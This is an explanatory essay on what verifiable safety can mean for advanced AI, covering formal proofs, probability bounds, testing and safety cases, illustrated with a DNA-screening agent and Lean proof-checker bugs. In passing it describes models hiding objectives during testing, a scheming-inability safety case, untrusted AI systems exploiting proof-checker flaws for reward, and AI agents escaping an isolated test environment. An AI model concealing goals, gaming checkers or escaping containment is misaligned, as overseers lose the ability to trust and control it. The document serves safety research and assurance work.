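# What "verifiable safety" can mean for advanced AI: formal proof, probability bounds and evidence that a good outcome is likely

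## What a safety claim says and how it can be supported

Verifiable safety means that people can establish that an AI system is safe, by proof or by evidence, before they depend on it. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already have to pass strict certification, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the most capable AI systems should face standards at least as strict. Governments have begun to make related demands. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, count seventeen laws, guidelines and similar instruments that at least thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026. They find that such rules increasingly call for reviewable evidence, such as evidence that a system has no hidden objectives. The rules are often vague about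 what evidence would count. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers can correctly interpret a system's output but prescribes no method for verifying that they do.

Two engineers might each honestly call an AI system "verified safe" and mean very different things. One has a mathematical proof that a certain failure cannot happen, whatever input the system receives. The other has run the system a hundred thousand times and never seen it fail. Safety concerns every input, and no finite list of passed tests covers them all. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes this point formally (the Greek letters are logicians' labels for statements that begin "for every" and "there exists"). But the tests have the advantage of using the real system on a real machine, whereas the proof is about a mathematical description of that system.

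Researchers use the word "verification" just as loosely. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, first define it as proving that a system has certain formal properties, then a few lines later widen it to any method that gives "high confidence" that the system has them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants, uses a still looser definition that includes "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification.

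A safety claim is a statement that a given system will not cause a given harm, under given conditions and over a given period. It is separate from the standard of verification, which is the kind and strength of support that a regulator, a company or the public demands before accepting such a claim.

### The four parts of a safety claim

We can judge whether a safety claim is true only if it specifies which harm and system it covers, under what conditions and for how long it holds, and with what confidence. Engineers outside AI arrived at much the same list. The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that puts limits on a well-defined property and on the uncertainty about it, for a certain duration and under stated conditions.

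A safety claim needs to specify how severe a harm it covers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, for example billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It says the developer must then translate "no catastrophe" into the absence of concrete, observable events, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaving the company's server.

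In a safety claim, "the AI" can mean the model alone or the model together with everything around it. Clymer and colleagues call the wider version a "macrosystem", which includes models, ordinary software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. The choice of boundary can change whether the system counts as safe. A model that answers dangerous questions is unsafe by itself, but it may be part of a safe system if a filter blocks those questions. Drawing on decades of research into industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents happen even when every component works as its designers intended. A good benchmark score for the model therefore does not establish that the whole arrangement of software, staff and incentives is safe.

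Whoever draws the boundary also has to list what matters outside it. In the worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a company called RobotCorp makes a safety claim about its own configuration of Google's Gemini 2.5, including the software and permissions that let the model submit code changes. The claim does not cover the model as Google supplies it, but still depends on that model.

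Conditions matter because evidence from one setting is weaker in another. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker to regulators as sufficient evidence for the same subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

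The period a claim covers also matters. Clymer and colleagues attach each claim to a "deployment window" and propose that regulators reassess the system before anyone extends the window. For some harms, a claim needs to cover the operational lifetime, which is the whole period in which a system and its copies are in use, including updates and changes in their surroundings. A claim about the operational lifetime is partly about versions of the system that do not exist yet.

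A safety claim may include a probability, and people can be more or less confident that the probability is right. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the deployment window as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. How far to trust a figure like that depends on how a team reached it, since the team could get the same number from a proof or from a guess.

Even a careful published claim can leave much of this open. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers worked on it part-time for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the argument's clarity, but they found that it did not define "severe harm" and had to set their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses,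 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a research group or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The period the claim covered was also a problem, because DeepMind had commercial reasons to build into later models some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make this one safe.

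### Verification and validation

A system can meet its specification, the exact and usually mathematical statement of what it must or must not do, and still cause harm. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification is what people wanted. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual mnemonic, from 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

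Russell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own dirt container. Its designers instruct it to clean up as much dirt as possible. The best way to follow this instruction is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The robot passes verification, but its designers should have specified a clean floor.

Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". The theorem gives no protection if $\phi$ is false in the real world, or if $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. Nobody can prove in the same straightforward way that $\psi$ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to prove it against, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

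The judgement can be wrong even when people are looking for mistakes. Kroll and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that helped decide which high-risk patients in the United States should get extra care. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model consistently underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but missed this problem. Even a correct proof that the model predicted costs accurately would not have fixed it.

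"Assurance" is ambiguous in the same way. As ISO/IEC/IEEE use the term, it can cover whether the specification meets real needs, whether the working system meets the specification, or both, so it helps to ask which a company means. Having both is better but may still not be enough. Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers usually verify and validate components under conditions they thought of in advance, while many accidents come from interactions that nobody anticipated.

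### Four standards of verification

Most proposals for showing that an advanced AI system is safe use one or more of four kinds of support.

| Standard | What its supporter can show | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A derivation, each step of which a computer can check, that the failure cannot happen | The specification is right and the mathematical description fits the real system |
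| Sound probability bound | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, and the assumed probabilities are right |
| Statistical evidence | An inference about the failure rate from a sample of observed behaviour | Future cases resemble the sample |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with its evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use | The argument has no gap that its reviewers missed |

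Dalrymple and colleagues work mainly with the first two, always relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. They rank the tools that produce such guarantees from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), while probabilistic guarantees are more practical but can miss rare events. That is a serious weakness if the rare event is a catastrophic failure, with harm so vast and irreversible that nobody can learn from it and try again.

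The order of the table is not a strict ranking, since a proof of a trivial property is worth less than a good test record for the property people care about. The right standard also depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu judge that behavioural tests are sufficient to show that a model has some ability, or to bound its demographic bias. They judge such tests insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, since a model that conceals its objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.

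The standards can also be used together, and a safety case can contain the other three. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, lists both formal methods and testing among the kinds of evidence a safety case can use. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks. They think the AI industry should do the same, but that opaque trained models make the firm guarantees hard to get.

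"Verifiable" can also mean that outsiders can check a claim for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "treaty-grade verification" for the most demanding version, in which an auditor's conclusions deserve confidence even if the audited company takes every opportunity to cut corners and deceive. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it or if the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion, though a fragile claim may still be true. A claim can have a correct proof that outsiders cannot check, for example because a company keeps both the proof and the system secret. A company might also publish a test that anyone can easily rerun but that establishes very little.

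### An AI agent that screens DNA orders

The four standards are easier to compare using a single example. Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a few of the orders they could receive would help someone cause great harm. In this example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human help) reads every order for these companies and approves or refuses it. The agent handles one million orders a day for ten years, or 3.65 billion decisions, and must never approve a dangerous order. All figures for this agent are illustrative.

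Dalrymple and colleagues include an agent much like this one among their sample problems. Their specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could be used to make something harmful and to accept sequences with good uses. The second requirement is needed because an agent that refused every order would satisfy the first perfectly but put the companies out of business.

The four parts of the claim take some work to specify even here. The harm is the approval of an order that meets a written definition of "dangerous". The system could be the model alone, but then the claim would not cover an employee who overrides a refusal, so it is better to include the model's software, all of its copies and the staff who can overrule it. The conditions include customers who try to deceive the agent. The period is the full ten years, during which the companies will probably replace the model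 more than once and biologists may identify a danger that no list includes. The level of confidence required depends on the standard.

With a formal proof, the agent's developer could claim that the system does not approve any possible order that meets the written definition of "dangerous". This claim involves no probability and covers all 3.65 billion decisions. But it applies only to the version of the system in the proof, so every update needs a new proof. If the definition omits some kind of dangerous order, the system could approve such an order and the theorem would still be true.

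A sound probability bound would support a claim such as "the probability that the system approves even one dangerous order in ten years is at most one in a thousand", given stated assumptions about, for example, how often dangerous orders arrive and how cleverly customers disguise them. This ten-year limit differs from a limit on the risk of each decision, because small risks add up over billions of decisions.

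The developer might instead have test results. Suppose testers drew 300,000 dangerous orders at random from a large collection and the agent refused them all. The developer could then claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent would approve no more than about one in 100,000 dangerous orders from that collection. This claim is about the agent's actual behaviour and doesn't require a mathematical description of the agent. But it applies only to orders like the ones tested, and a determined customer has good reason to send a different kind. The companies also need to know how many dangerous orders will come before they can turn the error rate into a risk.

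In a safety case, the developer would argue that the whole arrangement is acceptably safe for these companies to use. The developer would go through the ways a dangerous order might get approved, including mistakes by the model, deception by customers, tampering with the software and overrides by staff, and give evidence that each is unlikely enough. The evidence could include a proof about one piece of software and the test results. The conclusion would be a judgement, for instance that the chance of a dangerous approval before the next annual review is below the regulator's limit, and the regulator's experts would have to decide whether they believe it.

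## Formal proof: how it covers every case and what it depends on

To prove that the DNA-screening system never approves a dangerous order, its developer has to account for every order a customer could send. A critic can disprove the claim with one dangerous order that the system approves, and anyone can confirm the failure by sending that order again.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, express the difference in symbols. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, breaks its specification within $s$ steps. A computer can always settle one such case by running $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps. "$P$ is unsafe" then means

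$$\exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

(some input produces a violation after some number of steps), while "$P$ is safe" means

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P, x, s)$$

A program is safe if no input $x$ produces a violation after any number of steps $s$. One pair of values for $x$ and $s$ that produces a violation proves the program unsafe, but a passed test rules out a violation for only one pair.

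If a search has found no violation, the program may have none, or the search may not have reached it yet. Mathematicians who search for a proof and don't find one lose little but time. But a company that treats a search that found no flaws as evidence of safety will keep relying on the system, and may later be harmed by a flaw the search missed.

Testing a program in every possible state would amount to a proof, and a real computer has only finitely many states. But a program with one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) has up to $2^{8192}$ states, a number with about 2,500 digits. Nobody can check them all, so a proof has to cover them without testing each one.

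### An invariant proof for a release gate

Programmers usually cover every case with an invariant, a property that stays true however long the program runs. Suppose the companies put a small ordinary program, the release gate, between the AI agent and the machines that make the DNA. The gate stores each order with a status, and it keeps a log of every sequence that it has sent to the machines. It can do four things:

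- **Receive:** store a new order and mark it "waiting".
- **Check:** compare a waiting order with the written definition of "dangerous". If the order falls outside the definition and the agent has approved it, mark it "cleared". Otherwise mark it "refused".
- **Send:** pass a cleared order to the machines, write its sequence in the log and mark it "sent".
- **Amend:** at the customer's request, replace the sequence in an order that has not gone out yet, and mark the order "waiting" again.

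A violation is a dangerous sequence in the log. To prove that none ever occurs, the developer has to prove an invariant $I$ with two parts: no order marked "cleared" is dangerous, and no sequence in the log is dangerous. The second part is true of the gate but too weak to prove by itself, because it allows a state in which the log is clean but a dangerous order is marked "cleared". The next Send would put that order in the log. The gate never reaches such a state, but the proof needs the first part of $I$ to exclude it.

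Kang and Kim give three conditions that together make a program safe, and each concerns a single state or a single step.

1. $I$ holds at the start. The gate begins with no orders and an empty log, so nothing in it is dangerous.
2. Every step preserves $I$. Receive adds only a waiting order. Check clears an order only after finding that it falls outside the definition. Send adds a cleared order to the log, and because $I$ held before the step, that order is not dangerous. Amend puts in a new sequence that might be dangerous, but it also takes away the "cleared" status.
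3. $I$ excludes a violation. If no sequence in the log is dangerous, no dangerous sequence has gone out.

So $I$ holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for all 3.65 billion decisions and any that follow. The argument takes a few lines and does not depend on which orders arrive or in what sequence.

The theorem also does not depend on how the AI agent reaches its decisions. It remains true if the agent is confused or a customer has deceived it, because the proof treats the agent only as a source of approvals. Proving things about a small program around an AI model is therefore attractive, and much easier than proving things about the neural network. But the companies also want the agent to catch dangerous orders that the written definition leaves out, and the theorem does not cover those.

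An attempted proof can also expose a mistake. If the programmer forgot to reset the status in Amend, a customer could get a harmless order cleared and then swap in a dangerous one. A test of a hundred thousand orders would miss this if none was amended after clearance, but the proof would fail at Amend. It would also fail if the companies added an Override step that let staff clear a refused order. The developer would then have to remove the step or prove a weaker theorem, such as "no dangerous order goes out unless a named employee has signed for it".

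### No single method works for every program

A proof is possible for the gate, but Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it is safe. Suppose a checker $D$ could always determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of a program, uses $D$ to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input, and does the opposite, running forever if $D$ outputs "stops" and stopping if $D$ outputs "runs forever". When $G$ receives its own code, $D$ is wrong whichever output it gives, so $D$ cannot exist.

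Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. Facts about a program's text, such as its length, are still easy to check.

A general safety checker would also solve Turing's halting problem. For any program $M$, we can write a new one that runs $M$ and then, if $M$ ever stops, does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this argument to Alfonseca and colleagues (2021). Pérez-Acle's own example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

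Pérez-Acle then considers a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether each program may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowed programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs a certificate that a computer can check in finite time. If the rule is "never perform a forbidden action", a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that break it, because the certificate is the number of steps after which the violation occurs. But no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that comply. If the rule is "never let the output depend on a secret" or "always answer eventually", no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

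The proof also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate that it is safe, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would find it and do the forbidden thing. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but the rulebook can't certify it. The program is only about as long as the rulebook.

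Time limits make it possible to check every program, but not always quickly. If every program must finish within a million steps, a gatekeeper can run each one for a million steps and see whether it does anything unsafe. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as that full run. Kang and Kim prove that a search for attacks will report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, whatever computable method proposes the attacks and whatever rule determines when to give up. A stronger AI model finds more flaws in the same time, but an empty search still does not prove safety.

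Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but proves that no algorithm can do this for all possible finite configurations at once. The paper then considers AI systems that change themselves, using a rule that turns each program into its next version. Whether safety survives the update is a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour, at least if the rule makes some safe program unsafe, so Rice's theorem again rules out a general algorithm for deciding it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) has a similar result about certifying that a proposed change makes an agent better.

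None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular program. Kang and Kim call the opposite view a misreading, because Turing's theorem rules out only a single procedure that classifies all programs. It likewise rules out a single procedure that settles all of mathematics, yet people still prove theorems. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given theory, but a developer does not need to start with one of those. If the proof for the release gate fails, the developer can rewrite the gate until a proof succeeds. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that they can prove it safe before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof later.

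The same reply works against Gumbau Mezquita's strongest conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose an AI agent adds patterns to the release gate's definition of "dangerous" every night, using an update program that can add patterns but never delete them. The gate's behaviour may keep changing forever, but a short induction proves that every version refuses everything the original refused. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that a system limited to such updates is not "general" in the paper's sense, which requires unrestricted self-modification. But then the theorem is a reason to restrict how a system may modify itself, and does not show that powerful systems must be unverifiable.

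A program that screens other people's programs also doesn't need perfect rules. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a way of running small extension programs inside an operating system's core, admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Proof-carrying code instead requires whoever submits a program to supply a proof that it is safe.

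The undecidability results matter most when an adversary writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But when programs were written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that stopped before the time limit gave the wrong answer. A company that runs code from an AI system it does not trust should expect to be closer to the adversarial case, so it has good reason to require proofs with the code.

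### The proof checker and the theory

According to Kang and Kim, a computer-checked proof guarantees the real system's safety only if four conditions hold. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must mean what people intended, and the system in use must not be able to do anything that its mathematical model cannot do.

A formal proof is accepted or rejected by a program called a proof checker, which can have bugs like any other program. In Lean, a widely used programming language and proof checker, a small core called the kernel makes the final decision. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed five flaws that allowed a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Any statement follows from False, so a person who can prove it can also prove that an unsafe system is safe.

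Patrick Hulin found one of these flaws with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the release notes from Lean (2026) announced a fix on 22 July. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. This famous unsolved conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof.

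The Lean developers trace the error to two unrelated bugs, in an account quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had a different bug, so both accepted the false proof. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the Lean team released a fix within an hour.

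Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more flaws, found with the company's internal models. Lean's patch release of 21 August fixed them, and the main release of 14 September included the fixes and extra checks. One flaw made the kernel's result for a query depend on which queries it had processed earlier. Another made it treat a malformed expression as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. The third was in Lean's memory manager, and exploiting it required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

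Independent checkers would have caught some of these flaws. According to Lean's notes on the September release, nanoda rejected both exploits of the question-order flaw and did not share the memory flaw, but accepted the false proof based on the malformed expression. Another checker, lean4lean, probably did not have that last flaw, but it did have the bug behind the Collatz disproof because its developers had copied the relevant part from the official kernel. Using several checkers is therefore a safeguard if different people have written them from scratch. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro also works towards a proof that a checker for Lean is correct, and this work has already exposed one bug.

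All three of Selsam's flaws require a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly threaten mathematicians who check their own work. They matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted AI system. A developer who rewards such a system whenever a checker accepts its proof also rewards it for finding a flaw in the checker. Attacks can also exploit faults outside the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a function for cutting up text. Other proof checkers, including Isabelle, have had similar problems, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges.

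The theory is the set of axioms and rules that the checker implements, and it must be consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction. Kang and Kim show that if a consistent theory proves a program safe, the program is safe. Suppose the theory proves a program safe, but the program commits a violation on some input after some number of steps. Anyone could run the program for that many steps and turn the record into a formal proof of the violation. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, which is a contradiction.

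Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust in the theory has to remain. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions, because all the proofs in a theory share a single assumption that logicians have studied for a century. Gödel's limit does cause a problem for an AI system that approves its own successors. A theory cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true, so a system that reasons in that theory cannot trust its successor merely because the successor will act only on proofs in the same theory. *The Self-Improvement Problem* traces research on this "Löbian obstacle" back to 2013.

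### The definitions

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to decide whether it is the theorem they need. Lean translates what a person writes into a simpler language before its kernel checks the proof. The Ethereum Foundation warns that a mistake in this translation could also result in a valid proof of the wrong statement.

More often, people write down a statement that covers less than they think. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote and verified a Lean version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. One of its main theorems, as stated on slides from Lean (2026), is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit you set. This guarantee is useful, but it would also hold for a "compression" program that left all data unchanged. And it covers only files that the library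 itself has made, whereas an attacker would send one made in some other way.

For the release gate, nearly all the difficulty is in defining "dangerous". If the definition is a list of known harmful sequences, the theorem does not cover a slightly altered sequence with the same effect. The developer can add "or anything similar", but then "similar" needs a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. If that definition is too broad, the gate refuses legitimate medical research even though the proof is still valid.

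Checking that a formal statement matches what people meant is becoming the scarce part of the work, because AI systems can now write formal proofs in bulk. Kang and Kim recount that in October 2026 OpenAI published about 720 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. One of the Lean files concerns the zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Lean can check the proof, but people have to read the definitions to see whether the function in the file is the one number theorists mean. They at least have an established definition to compare it with, whereas nobody has an agreed mathematical statement of "this AI system will not cause a catastrophe". Even in cryptography, where precise definitions are normal, human experts often have to check how a theorem is formulated because Lean proofs are highly sensitive to it, according to *some notes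 about anthropics new results* (2026).

### The match between the model and the real system

A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of how the program runs. In the model of the release gate, Check is a single step, so nothing can happen between comparing the order with the definition and marking it "cleared". On real servers that process many orders at once, a customer's amendment might arrive between the two, and the gate would then clear a sequence it had never examined. The proof would still be correct, because this cannot happen in the model.

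Hardware can differ from the model as well. Coopersmith (2026), writing on a security mailing list, recalled that formal proofs did not protect anyone from the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, because the processors did things that the models ruled out. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. Kang and Kim argue that a valid proof about the model of that environment would not have prevented the escape.

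The compression library illustrates what proofs do and do not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked the library without being told that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the library more than 105 million times on deliberately malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive for software of this kind.

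It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of the library that reads archive files had no theorems, and it accepted without checking whatever size a file gave for its contents. A 156-byte file that falsely declared an enormous size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every Lean program while it runs. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime miscalculated the size and reserved a tiny one, so data could overflow into memory used for something else. Every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, so no theorem about the library could have excluded this bug.

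The archive reader's missing theorems are the easier problem, since someone can write them. The runtime bug is harder to guard against, because the proofs about the library assume that the runtime is correct. A developer could verify the runtime too, but that proof would depend on a model of the processor. Eventually the developer has to compare a model with a physical machine, and only observation can show whether they agree. Kang and Kim write that people can use the same checker, theory and definitions for many proofs, but must check that the model matches the real system for each system they deploy.

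### Provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have worked with this kind of conditional guarantee since 1979, when Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof of security. Luke Muehlhauser used this example in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) to warn against expecting too much of proofs about AI.

In Rabin's scheme, the receiver picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product $n$. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender squares it, divides by $n$ and sends the remainder. To read the message, someone has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder when divided by $n$. Rabin proved that anyone who can do this for messages in general can also find the two secret primes.

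A small example shows why. Let $n = 77$. Squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77. Suppose someone has a method for finding square roots of 23, and it returns 45. This is also correct, since $45^2 = 2025$ leaves remainder 23 too. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. A number like 23 has four square roots here, and two of them lead to a secret prime, so a few tries are enough. Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring $n$.

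The theorem has been proved, but it makes the scheme secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. People believe factoring is hard because many capable mathematicians have long tried and failed to find a fast method. The theorem also assumes that the attacker gets no help from the receiver. If the receiver will decrypt numbers the attacker chooses, the attacker can use the receiver to find square roots, and the calculation in the security proof then reveals the secret primes.

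Assumptions about what is hard to compute can weaken after people come to depend on them. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms, though none that threatened systems in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results*, outsiders can check some such findings far more easily than others. Anthropic's attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys and sign messages of their choice.

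Anthropic's result on AES, a widely used cipher, is a subtler speed-up of an attack and harder to check. A Lean proof can help check it, but only if it proves the right theorem. AES has no proof like Rabin's, and people trust it because years of attacks have failed to break it.

The release gate could inherit the same kind of risk. If the companies choose the weaker theorem, under which a dangerous order can go out only when a named employee has signed for it, they will probably use digital signatures. The proof then has to assume that nobody can forge one. A new method of forging signatures would end the protection, even though the gate was unchanged and every step of its proof was still correct.

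## Proving limits on an AI system's effects in the world

The theorem about the release gate concerns only a log on a computer. The companies would rather have a proof that their DNA does not start epidemics, which requires a mathematical description of what happens after an order ships.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the world.

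### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee combines a world model with a specification of acceptable outcomes, written in the world model's terms. A third component, the verifier, checks whether the system's behaviour, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can inspect.

For the screening agent, an output might be "approve this order". The world model would describe what a customer could do with the DNA, and the specification might limit the probability that anybody falls ill as a result. The verifier would calculate whether approving the order keeps the probability below the limit. If it can't show this, the order does not go out. As with the release gate, the agent can remain a black box.

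A world model doesn't have to predict everything. Nobody can forecast what each customer will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing every action open to the customer and requiring the verifier to show that the specification holds for all of them. This is safer than guessing, but if some action could turn even a harmless sequence into a weapon, the agent could approve nothing.

Their definition allows three kinds of guarantee: a proof that the system never violates the specification, a sound bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that approaches the correct value the longer the computation runs. Suppose a company runs a verifier for a day and gets a result of one in a million. If this is a sound bound, the risk according to the world model is at most one in a million, even if the company stops the computation there. If it is a converging estimate,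 the figure may be far too low, and the company may have no way of telling how far.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
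| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against known science | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
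| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, each of which people audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, directed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
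| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. That excludes methods at levels 6 and 7, which converge but give no indication of how close they are. A system can therefore meet the paper's definition of "guaranteed safe" without having what the paper considers a strong guarantee.

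A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A level 9 verifier could produce a flawless proof about a level 1 simulator that has learned incorrect biology. The authors allow a single system to mix levels, for example by using a much stricter model for its own sensors than for the people it deals with.

### Verifying the weights, the outputs or the software

A developer who wants a proof about the screening system has to decide whether to prove something about the neural network's weights, each decision the network proposes, or the ordinary software around the network.

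Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a trained network's output stays within some limit for every input in a given range. They often begin by calculating a range for each neuron's value. Suppose the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes $a = \max(0, x)$, another computes $b = \max(0, -x)$, and the network's output is $a + b$. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier adds the two maximums and gets an upper limit of 2. This limit is correct but higher than necessary, because $a$ and $b$ can't both be above zero, so the output never exceeds 1.

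To prove the tighter limit, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, $b$ is 0. If $x$ is negative, $a$ is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases. But every neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could need up to $2^{300}$ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks of this size that were designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

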